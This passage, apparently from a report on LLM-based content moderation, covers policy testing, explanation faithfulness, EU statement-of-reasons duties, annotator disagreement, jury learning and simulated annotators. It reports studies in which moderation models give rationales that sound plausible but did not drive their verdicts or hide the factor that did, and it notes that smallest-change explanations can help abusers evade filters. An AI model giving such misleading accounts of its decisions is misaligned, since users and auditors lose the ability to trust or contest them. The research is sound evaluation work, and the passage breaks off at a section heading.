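OpenAI recommends a policy with four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short borderline examples. The policy should avoid words such as "usually", specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and specify when to escalate a case. Numbering the rules lets the model output the number of the one it applied.

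The best length for a policy is less clear. In OpenAI's early tests, 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 300 to 450 English words, seemed to work best, although the models gave reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI also found that accuracy fell slightly with each additional policy in the prompt. In the Bluesky test, however, models did better with thousands of words than with 242. Detailed exceptions seem worth including despite the added length, but an operator should compare a short and a long version on its own posts.

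Large platforms will have to shorten their policies for the classifier. Majumdar and colleagues count more than 26,000 words in Meta's. If a platform publishes the long version and gives the classifier a summary, users aren't reading the rules the classifier applies. Publishing the exact policy text used in the prompt would fix that.

Before relying on a policy, the operator can test whether the model follows it:

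1. **Write the opposite rule.** For a gaming forum, one version might allow insults between players and the other forbid them. The operator collects 100 posts with such insults and runs each under both versions. A model that ignores the rule will get 100 of the 200 verdicts right, which looks like 50% accuracy, but it won't get both verdicts right for a single post.
2. **Add posts whose verdict should stay the same.** A death threat should break both versions and a question about game settings should break neither. Otherwise a model could pass the first test by changing its verdict whenever the wording changes.
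3. **Delete only the rule that a post breaks.** The verdict should then change to permitted. When Li and colleagues tried this, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply written rules, changed it in only 36%.
4. **Shuffle the rules.** Their order shouldn't matter unless the policy says so. Shuffling them reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.
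5. **Run the new policy on old posts.** People should read the posts whose verdicts change, since these often reveal a definition that is too broad or an exception that is missing.
6. **Repeat the audit for each group and language.** A model can follow a policy closely and still treat groups unequally if the policy leaves one out, as with Hy4 and immigrants.

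## Explaining individual decisions

A user can read the policy a classifier applies and still not know why a particular post was removed. Some policy-following classifiers give a reason with each verdict, and general-purpose LLMs can write one on request. But a reason can sound right without having influenced the verdict, in which case it misleads anyone who relies on it.

### Five kinds of explanation

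Suppose a classifier flags the post "Keep those immigrants out of our club". The platform could explain the verdict in five ways.

| Explanation | Example | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "immigrants out" | A reviewer with a few seconds per post |
| Cited rule | Rule 4b: no calls to exclude people because of their immigration status | A user preparing an appeal |
| Stated rationale | "The post calls for barring people from a club because they are immigrants." | The user, and a reviewer checking the verdict |
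| Reasoning trace | Several paragraphs weighing Rule 4b against an exception for quotations | An auditor looking for repeated mistakes |
| Smallest change | The classifier would have passed the post if it had named "reporters" instead of "immigrants" | An auditor testing for bias, or a user who wants to edit the post |

Highlighting the words behind a decision works badly when the hostility doesn't come from any single word, as Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is easy to check, because anyone with access to the classifier can make the edit and run it again, but knowing that change also helps people get abuse past the filter. A reasoning trace may not exist. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, with reasoning mode on, whether "Stop confusing liberals with facts"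 was toxic, the response contained no reasoning.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the verdict, and plausible if it convinces a reader. But an explanation can be faithful even when the classifier applied the wrong rule. According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), moderation also requires the rationale to apply the written policy correctly and the verdict to follow from the rationale.

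The simplest test removes whatever the explanation names and checks whether the verdict changes. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, do this with the words an explanation quotes. They replace those words with a mask and measure how far the model's probability $p$ that the text is hateful moves:

$$\text{quotation faithfulness} = |\,p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{masked}}\,|$$

Suppose the classifier gives the club post a probability of 0.92. If the explanation quotes "immigrants" and masking that word lowers the probability to 0.15, the score is 0.77. If it quotes "our club" and the probability only falls to 0.90, the score is 0.02, so those words barely affected the verdict. A low score doesn't prove that the explanation is false, though, because a post with two slurs may still be hateful when only one is masked.

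Another way to test an explanation is to change a detail it doesn't mention and see whether the verdict changes. In Wang and Song's audit, Hy4 allowed "I really can't stand women like you" on the grounds that it expressed dislike of one individual, but flagged the version about trans people. Both versions address one person, so by that reasoning both should have been allowed. The group named affected the verdict, but the rationale didn't mention it. Even if the two sentences differ in meaning, the rationale should have given that difference as the reason. A reviewer who saw only the first sentence and its plausible rationale would have had no cause for suspicion.

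One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to insert a word that changes the verdict and check whether the explanation mentions it. A wordy explanation can pass by mentioning everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that one common faithfulness score was highly sensitive to explanation length for this reason.

### How well moderation rationales do

Guard models that reason before answering generally come without any analysis of whether their explanations are faithful, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026).

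Hu and Lee asked seven models to label texts from six hate speech datasets and explain each label. These are some of the results on HateCheck:

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-8B | 92.7% | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-27B | 85.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen-7B | 83.2% | 0.63 |

Mistral was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but masking the words it quoted in its explanations changed its verdicts far less. An operator who chose the more accurate model would therefore get the worse explanations.

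However, a model that called every text harmless and quoted words at random would score close to 1, because Hu and Lee subtract the change from 1 when a model labels a text harmless. The averages combine scores for harmful and harmless verdicts, so small differences between models mean little.

Three experts also read 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. When the model's verdict conflicted with the dataset's label, they sided with the model 75% of the time if the explanation had a high overall score, and 23% of the time if it had a low one. Hu and Lee take this as a sign that good explanations can expose bad labels. They may be right, but the experts could see the explanations when they judged, so the explanations could also have persuaded them to agree with the model.

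A rationale can also repeat the policy's wording when the policy did not determine the decision. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested general models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled as reclaimed or derogatory by members of the insulted communities. The systems were run with and without definitions of the two uses in the prompt. With the definitions, words such as "camaraderie", "pride" and "low opinion" became prominent in the rationales. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt with definitions, even became the most distinctive term in rationales for calling the n-word derogatory.

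The verdicts didn't improve to match. Agreement with the community's labels rose for four systems, including GPT-4o, but for Llama 3 and WildChat the definitions made more verdicts wrong than they corrected. These are older models, and counting words can't show what caused any one verdict. Still, a reviewer shouldn't take a rationale phrased like the policy as evidence that the model applied the policy.

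Mothilal and colleagues tested whether models are consistent about the reasons they give. Four models judged texts from five toxicity datasets, listed their reasons, and then answered questions about the list. Llama 3.3 70B answered that its full list was sufficient for more than 90% of texts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was less consistent. It answered that it needed no more information for about 40–60% of texts, but supplied extra reasons at least 80% of the time.

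Even the largest model rarely accepted that any one of its reasons was enough to make a text toxic, scoring between 0.06 and 0.14 out of 1 on this measure. Mothilal and colleagues count that as a failure because they think a single violation makes a text toxic. I would give this result less weight than the others if toxicity can build up from several mild insults, none of which would be enough alone. Consistent explanations can also be unfaithful, since a model could repeat the same false reason every time.

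A different problem with reasoning traces is that the model may have settled on its verdict before writing them. In an experiment in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a guard model wrote its reasoning afresh several times for each input, and the majority verdict differed from the original for only 5.08% of inputs. The model's internal confidence that a text was harmful was roughly 0.67 both before and after the reasoning. This unchanged confidence suggests that the reasoning justified a verdict the model had already reached. The stable verdicts alone would be weak evidence of this, because sound reasoning should also reach the same answer each time.

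The best evidence on smallest-change explanations comes from outside moderation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model had to classify a text, edit it just enough to reverse its own verdict, and then classify the edited version. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Telling models to identify the key evidence before editing made their explanations more plausible but less faithful, because the edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as important but reversed the verdict less reliably.

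Developers can directly train models to give faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes changing one factor in a prompt, checking whether the model's decision changes, and rewarding the model for mentioning that factor only if the decision changed. Another approach trains classifiers to rely on the words that people marked as hateful. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that this made explanations more plausible and more faithful in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. However, *ExPO-HM* (2025) found that standard ways of training a model to explain before it classifies usually made it less accurate in tests on hateful memes.

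### Huang's case for legitimacy over accuracy

Tao Huang's *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that researchers have put too much effort into making LLM moderators accurate. In easy cases the answer is clear, and users want it quickly and correctly. Hard cases involve complicated facts, vague or conflicting rules, or a rule whose wording defeats its purpose. Reasonable people disagree about these cases, so there is no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Platforms also hold great power over speech without having been elected, and Huang thinks the losing side in a hard case will accept that power only if the platform gives good reasons and a fair hearing. Huang therefore argues that LLMs should mainly sort hard cases from easy ones, write explanations, find context for reviewers and help users take part in the process.

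The distinction between easy and hard cases is sound, but sorting them is difficult. Huang suggests treating a case as hard when the model has low confidence or disagrees with a human moderator. If the model is confidently wrong, a hard case will be treated as easy. WildGuard, a guard model built for chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's test, so checking for inconsistency in its decisions would not have identified those posts as hard. The people whose speech a classifier misreads most consistently could then be the least likely to have their posts treated as hard cases.

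Huang argues that agreement is often impossible, citing the 43 free speech cases the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years. At least one judge dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided five to four. The court picks difficult cases, so these figures don't measure how common such cases are on a platform, but they support the claim that careful judges disagree.

Accuracy still matters in hard cases. People may disagree about whether a newspaper should print a slur, but a classifier that labels a quotation as the newspaper's own opinion is factually wrong. Huang also accepts that a platform should distribute errors fairly between groups, which requires measuring them.

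There is some evidence that people are more likely to accept a decision when they are given reasons for it. Huang cites research in which users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. This shows that they learned the rules or became more cautious, but not that they thought the decision was legitimate. Unitary, a company that sells moderation software, summarizes other research suggesting that whether people see a decision as legitimate also depends on whether they agree with it, so good reasons may not persuade many of the people it goes against.

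The hardest question for Huang is whether a stated reason can make a decision legitimate even if it isn't why the classifier made that decision. Arguably it can, since readers judge a court's opinion by whether its reasons support the ruling, not by whether they describe how the judge reached it. Suppose the classifier flagged the club post only because it contained "immigrants". The post does call for excluding people, so the rule still justifies removing it.

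But the same classifier would also flag "Our club welcomes immigrants", and the stated reason would hide why. An unfaithful reason would also make an appeal pointless. A user might disprove it by showing that the club post quoted a racist sign, but the classifier would reach the same verdict if it were run again. Huang welcomes LLMs' ability to write explanations for other systems' decisions, because it saves moderators time. This ability also means that a persuasive explanation is no evidence of a sound decision. An unfaithful reason can support a decision's legitimacy only if someone checks the reason against the rule and reverses the decision when the reason fails.

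### What explanations do for the people who read them

People tend to find LLM explanations convincing, even when they are wrong. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, 2,400 people rated explanations from GPT-3, a much older model, as fluent, informative and logically sound. The paper warns that such persuasive explanations could lead readers to misjudge whether a text is hateful.

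How an interface presents the explanation can reduce this danger. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law each post broke. One group had no AI help. Another saw a single suggested law with a rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected. Each person with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

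| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct law chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct law chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large, while the 4.7-point disadvantage when it was right could be chance. Taking both figures at face value, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the opposing arguments from that of leaving every option unselected. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

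Some people prefer a filter they can understand to one that works better. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), participants built their own comment filters by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting an LLM. One participant found prompting better at catching unwanted comments but still preferred rules for their transparency. With written rules, people could see exactly why a filter had removed a comment and predict what it would remove next.

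These studies offer little evidence on appeals. Participants in Sekwenz and colleagues' study were reporting other people's posts, and those in the GPT-3 study gave ratings. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, a platform could randomly vary the explanations it sends and compare how many wrongful removals users overturn. It should also count failed appeals, because an explanation that merely encourages everyone to appeal would also increase the number of reversals.

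### The duty to state reasons in the EU

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty applies when a service restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Restrictions include showing a post to fewer people as well as deleting it.

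The statement must cover several points, which the commentary *Article 17* and Logora's *Statement of reasons* summarise:

- what the service did, and on what legal or contractual ground
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on a user's report
- whether it used automated means
- how the user can contest the decision.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement of reasons as a tool to understand and potentially challenge moderation decisions. A cited rule and a short rationale best fit the requirements for this statement. The requirements don't include a reasoning trace or the smallest change that would reverse the verdict.

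The duty to give the facts relied on comes close to requiring that explanations be faithful. If a classifier removed a post without human involvement and an LLM then wrote a rationale based on facts that played no part in the decision, the statement would arguably misreport the facts relied on. A user could not detect this from the statement alone.

Before sending a rationale, the platform can check it by masking the words it quotes and running the classifier again. If the verdict barely changes, the platform can escalate the case. The classifier flagged 725 of the 10,000 posts in the earlier example, so this check would increase the number of classifier runs by only about 7%. It would also escalate some posts with several separate violations, where the rationale was true but incomplete.

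## Choosing whose judgements the classifier predicts

People who accept the same rule can still disagree about whether a post breaks it. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so its judgements depend on whose labels the developer used and how the developer settled disagreements between annotators. Most developers settle them by majority vote, often without treating it as a choice.

### Majority voting

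In a typical project, several annotators label each example and the developer keeps the most common label. This works well when disagreements come from careless mistakes. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of posts, independently of one another, the most common label is wrong on only about 6%.

Majority voting works badly when the same people dissent for the same reason every time. Suppose ten people label 100 comments that use a disability as an insult. The three disabled annotators call every comment toxic, and the other seven call every comment harmless, so the majority label is always "harmless". A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will score 100% when tested against them, while contradicting the disabled annotators on every comment.

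Training on all the labels doesn't solve the problem. The model learns that these comments have a 30% chance of being called toxic, so with a threshold of 50% it still lets them all through. The operator could lower the threshold to 25%, but the classifier would then also flag comments that offend three unusually strict people with nothing else in common, because the 30% figure doesn't show who objected.

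This much disagreement is common. In the toxicity data used in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets in which people rated texts on four- or five-point scales. Depending on the dataset, 34% to 63% of the texts had no rating that more than half of the annotators chose. Some of those splits are only between neighbouring points on the scale, but a single "correct" label still misrepresents what the annotators thought.

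### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a language model could reflect differing values:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model gives the answer that fits a perspective someone has chosen for it, such as a culture or a school of thought.
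- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

A yes-or-no classifier can't give several answers at once. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton form needs long replies. One way to produce them is Modular Pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a method in which a general model works with models built for particular communities, and another model merges the answers. A merged answer might help a human reviewer, but the platform must still keep or remove the post.

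The distributional form also needs adapting. If 30% of people found a comment toxic, a classifier that applied this form literally would remove three in every ten identical copies at random. An operator can sensibly treat the 30% as an estimate and use a separate rule to decide whether to remove the comment. Someone must also decide which population to match, since a comment that 30% of all Americans find toxic may seem toxic to 80% of the people it insults.

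Steering a model towards a stated point of view suits a classifier best, because it produces one verdict. Jury learning combines steering with the distributional approach. The operator chooses a small population, and the model estimates how its members would judge each post.

### How jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues built their system on 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 annotators. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with 1 meaning slightly toxic. The annotators also gave their gender, race, age, education and politics, and said whether they were parents and whether religion mattered to them. The system reaches a verdict on a new comment in six steps:

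1. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The system adds a learned list of numbers for one annotator, and others for the groups that the annotator belongs to. The group lists let it borrow information from similar people, which it needs because most annotators rated only about 20 comments. The annotator's own list captures how that person differs from the groups.
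3. A network of a kind designed for recommender systems combines the lists and predicts the score that this annotator would give. A film service predicts a viewer's ratings in much the same way, except that here nobody has rated the new comment yet, so the prediction has to come from its text.
4. The operator describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example "a Black woman" or "a conservative".
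5. The system draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit those descriptions, and averages the predicted scores within each jury.
6. It takes the median of the 100 averages and compares it with the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that the system draws only three juries, with averages of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. The median is 1.2, so with a threshold of 1 the comment counts as toxic. One of the three juries would have let it through, so the operator can see that the verdict depends partly on who was drawn. Using the median also limits the effect of a bad prediction. If an error had lowered the 0.8 to 0.1, the median would still be 1.2, but the mean would have dropped from 1.13 to 0.9 and reversed the verdict.

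The operator can allocate seats by topic, for instance by reserving six for Black jurors when a post is about racism. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows the operator how much the verdict depends on the jury's makeup. Suppose nine seats go to a group whose members would score a comment 0.6 and three go to a group whose members would score it 2.0. The average is 0.95, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the average to 1.07, and the comment comes down.

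### What the 2022 study measured

Gordon and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary classifier that used the same language model but gave one score per comment. The table shows the average gap between each model's predictions and people's real scores, in points on the 0 to 4 scale. All the comments were new to both models.

| Whose scores | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
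| All annotators in the test | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Jurors of the kinds that moderators chose | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| The average of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The ordinary classifier predicted Black annotators' views much less accurately than Asian annotators', and jury learning nearly closed that gap. An error of 0.62 is still large when the threshold is only 1 point above zero. The error in the last row is lower because averaging over a jury cancels some of the individual errors.

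A version of the model that was given the annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, which was 0.09 lower than the ordinary classifier's. Adding the annotators' identities lowered the error by another 0.20. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, even in the study that introduced seats for groups.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of these juries. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the dataset's annotators. Their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments. The annotators had disagreed more often about those comments (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

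These results show that moderators want juries different from the default one, and that the method changes many verdicts. They don't show that the new verdicts served the affected users better, because nobody asked those users. It's also unclear how many verdicts changed because of who sat on the juries, since the two systems differed in design too, and Gordon and colleagues report no comparison with a jury that had the same mix of people as the dataset. They claim only that the procedure is fairer, not that it leads to fairer outcomes.

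Later researchers have still predicted each annotator's judgements, but with different models. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model from many small networks and sent each prediction to the two or three that best suited the text and the annotator. They also retested jury learning on five datasets. It often came second, but it did much worse than their model on the toxicity data for which Gordon and colleagues had designed it. Only 40% of annotators in that test appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% for the other four datasets. That may explain the result, since jury learning depends heavily on having seen a person's earlier ratings. That dependence would also be a problem for a community whose members had never labelled anything.

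### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within groups

Seats for groups make most sense if the members of a group notice things that outsiders miss and broadly agree about them. Reclaimed slurs look like a good case, because insiders know how their own community uses the word. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. The annotators judged 100 texts for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). They also said whether a moderation model should report each text as hate speech if a member of the insulted group had written it, and whether it should if an outsider had.

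The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the amount that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.45 = 0.33 when pairs of annotators disagree on 30% of texts but would disagree on 45% if their answers were shuffled. It is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

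| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Which kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Agreement never rose above 0.33. The negative figure for the n-word may not mean that annotators disagreed much, because alpha can also fall to around zero when almost everyone gives the same answer and chance would produce little disagreement. But that can't explain the whole table. Annotators told the researchers that they often couldn't work out what a writer meant. For example, two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet that used the b-word about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other as nonsense.

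Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven of the annotators, who linked their views of a word to the culture they grew up in and the communities they joined later. A trans interviewee thought the f-word was mainly for gay men to reclaim, and so approached it as an outsider. Reserving a jury seat for "an LGBTQIA+ juror" would treat this person and a gay man who uses the word with friends as interchangeable.

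The study is small, and the researchers recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so it can't show how divided these communities are as a whole. Participants also judged the texts without the surrounding conversation. More context might have produced more agreement, but classifiers often judge posts without it too. Some research treats a community's majority label as the right answer, including Chance and Chang's test of whether definitions of reclaimed use improved verdicts. Because the community is divided, some of the "mistakes" in such a test may match what a large minority of its members think.

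The researchers then compared the share of annotators who would report each text with Perspective API's identity-attack score for it. On average, the two differed by 0.30 when annotators assumed an insider had written the text and by 0.22 when they assumed an outsider had, so Perspective's scores were closer to people's judgements of outsiders' posts. Nearly all of this difference comes from the n-word, where the gap was 0.42 for insiders and 0.14 for outsiders. The gaps were almost equal for the f-word (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word the insider gap was smaller (0.18 and 0.22).

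The n-word result fits Black users' complaints that platforms suppress their posts. A better jury would fix only part of this problem, since the right verdict depends on who wrote the post, and the classifier usually lacks that information. Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess authors' identities, because this would support surveillance.

### What a seat for a group represents

If members of a group disagree this much, a seat reserved for "a Black juror" doesn't guarantee any particular view. Gordon and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their system predicts each individual's judgement and uses the group only to decide who may fill a seat. Its interface shows where each juror's predicted score falls within the group's range, and how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently.

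This is a good reply to the objection that the method treats a group as if its members all agree, but the final verdict can still hide disagreement within a group. Suppose eight jurors would each score a post 0.6, and the other four seats go to a group in which half the members would score it 0 and half would score it 3. A jury's average reaches 1 only if at least three of those four seats go to people who would score it 3, which happens in about 31% of draws. The median average across juries is 0.9, so the post stays up. An operator who sees the 31% learns that the group is divided and can pass the case to a human reviewer. If the software acts on the median alone, half the group is overruled without anyone noticing, much as it would be under majority voting.

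Group membership also explains less of people's judgement than the design of the seats implies. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people had rated the same texts. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled a text. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

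Researchers disagree about how much such small differences can help a model. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that personal characteristics helped on toxicity data where an earlier study had found no benefit. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Cai and Zafarani trained simple classifiers on 1,400 random divisions of one hate speech dataset. Demographic information tended to help most when the training examples were clear and the test examples were contested.

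They then built a model that judges the text first and adjusts for the annotator's characteristics mainly when that judgement is uncertain. The adjustment improved predictions on comments that annotators disagreed about, but it could worsen them on comments that everyone had labelled the same way. This suggests that operators should use group seats for contested posts and leave clear violations to an ordinary classifier.

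### Simulated annotators

Jury learning needs labels from many people who are willing to describe themselves, and such labels are expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask an LLM to answer as a given kind of person. For example, *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes asking a model to judge a tweet attacking Muslims once as a Muslim and once as a Catholic.

An LLM that isn't told whose judgements to predict already matches some groups' judgements better than others'. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and compared the results with ratings by people from different demographic groups. When the prompt included no profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. In the models tuned to follow instructions, the difference in fit between White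 and Black annotators was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on a five-point scale.

Adding a profile often made this worse. On average, profiles seemed to have little effect on the tuned models, but they moved the models' answers closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, which are the groups an operator would most want to include. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and combining two characteristics increased the harm.

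One of the researchers' examples suggests that a model asked to answer as a member of a group can miss disagreement within that group. Four women had rated a sweary Reddit comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the most offensive rating. When Llama 70B answered as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the upper half of the scale. Four women are too few to represent women in general, however.

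Other tests also give poor results for prompting:

- Cai and Zafarani added annotators' characteristics to the prompts of three small models on two datasets. Accuracy, measured across all thresholds, fell in five of the six tests. The models date from 2023 and 2024.
- Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate texts as particular people. On the toxicity data, the best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by 0.93 points on average. A program that gave every comment the dataset's average score was off by 1.05. The other three models did worse than that program, and on two of the five datasets so did Llama.
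- *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave a model different personality types and found that its verdicts on hate speech changed. An operator who writes colourful descriptions of simulated jurors may therefore be changing the verdicts through details that were meant as decoration.

Fine-tuning on real people's ratings helps mostly by teaching the model about those individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five datasets. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators it had seen in training. Giving it an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved these predictions much more, and adding the characteristics to the ID made no further difference. For new annotators, the characteristics barely improved predictions compared with using the text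 alone.

The researchers then found that the gains went mainly to people with a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the test shared, whose description therefore identified them individually. The description brought no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had learned how one particular woman in her sixties with a graduate degree rates comments, but little about how women, people in their sixties or graduates rate them.

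Wang and colleagues defend the use of characteristics on the ground that these studies judge predictions one person at a time. Their argument is statistical. When a model predicts the average verdict of $n$ people, its expected squared error has two parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{model error} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the personal variation that no group characteristic explains. Suppose it is 0.20, and that knowing people's groups halves the model error from 0.02 to 0.01. The total error then falls only from 0.22 to 0.21 for one person, but from 0.0225 to 0.0125, or 44%, for the average of 80 people. A jury's verdict is also an average, so the second case is closer to what an operator needs.

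Their results fit this pattern. When they added profiles to the prompt and instructed models to reason about them, accuracy in predicting individuals' verdicts stayed at about 59%, but the squared error in predicting the pool's average verdict fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that gain may be an artefact. Without profiles, a model may predict the same yes or no for everyone, so its predicted share of yes verdicts is 0% or 100%. Any variation in predictions between profiles, even if meaningless, would move that share towards the middle, where real shares often lie.

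The finding also doesn't contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, because the average fit can improve while the fit for minority groups gets worse. An operator who wants to use simulated jurors should therefore first compare them with real ratings from each group on the jury. Without those ratings, the operator can't tell whether a simulated Black juror resembles Black users or a stereotype of them.

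### Who sits, with what weight, and who decides

Of the 16 moderators, 13 wanted diversity or equal representation on their juries, 10 gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked, and one reduced the seats of groups that might harm minorities. These aims conflict because equal representation gives the people under attack a few seats out of 12, while prioritizing them could give them most of the jury.

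An operator can define seats by people's values instead of their demographic group. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) finds that written summaries of people's values carry more information about their ratings than demographics do. Some seats could then go to people who put free expression first and others to people who put protection from insult first. An operator can also change the question that annotators answer. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), researchers asked 828 annotators, from inside and outside eight often-targeted groups, whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so an outsider who wasn't personally offended could still answer yes.

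Whichever description the operator uses, only people who labelled the data can sit on the jury. The dataset used for jury learning had few annotators with some combinations of characteristics, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested seats because they lacked people to fill them. Recruiting more people with rare combinations creates a privacy risk. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a rare combination can work as an ID. Anyone who obtains the data might therefore be able to identify the person and see what they find offensive.

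A juror's influence depends on how the system combines the scores. Suppose three of 12 jurors would score a post 4 and the other nine would score it 0. The average is exactly 1, so the post counts as toxic, although a majority vote would have passed it by nine to three. If seven jurors would score a post 1 and five would score it 0, a majority finds it at least slightly toxic, but the average is only 0.58, so the post stays up. Averaging therefore gives a minority with strong feelings more influence than voting does. An operator who gives a group three seats and then switches from averaging to voting may take away most of the group's influence even though it keeps its seats.

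Jury learning does not settle who makes these choices. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator could exclude a relevant group on purpose, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try alternatives. They also suggest that the people affected be able to object when an operator leaves someone out, as lawyers in American courts can when the other side removes jurors for forbidden reasons. Without such a right, a company could blame unpopular decisions on a jury it had picked itself, and it would still control which posts go to the jury.

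## Letting communities and users set their own standards

Even a carefully chosen jury produces one set of verdicts for everyone on a service, and a model shared by many services applies one standard across all of them. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warns of an "algorithmic monoculture" in which a few large models set the norms of online speech worldwide. Most platforms fine-tune someone else's model, so the effects of the developer's training carry over to their versions. Wisniak's example is that platforms have disproportionately labelled content about Palestine as terrorist. Platforms that don't correct this bias in their own versions will all silence the same people.

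The warning applies to both shared errors and shared values. Suppose a news report quotes mourners who call a dead man "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". If a classifier mistakes the report for praise of terrorists, every platform using it will repeat the error until someone improves the classifier. But if the platforms' rules forbid the word in any context, improving the classifier won't help, and the rule would have to change.

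### How alike the models are

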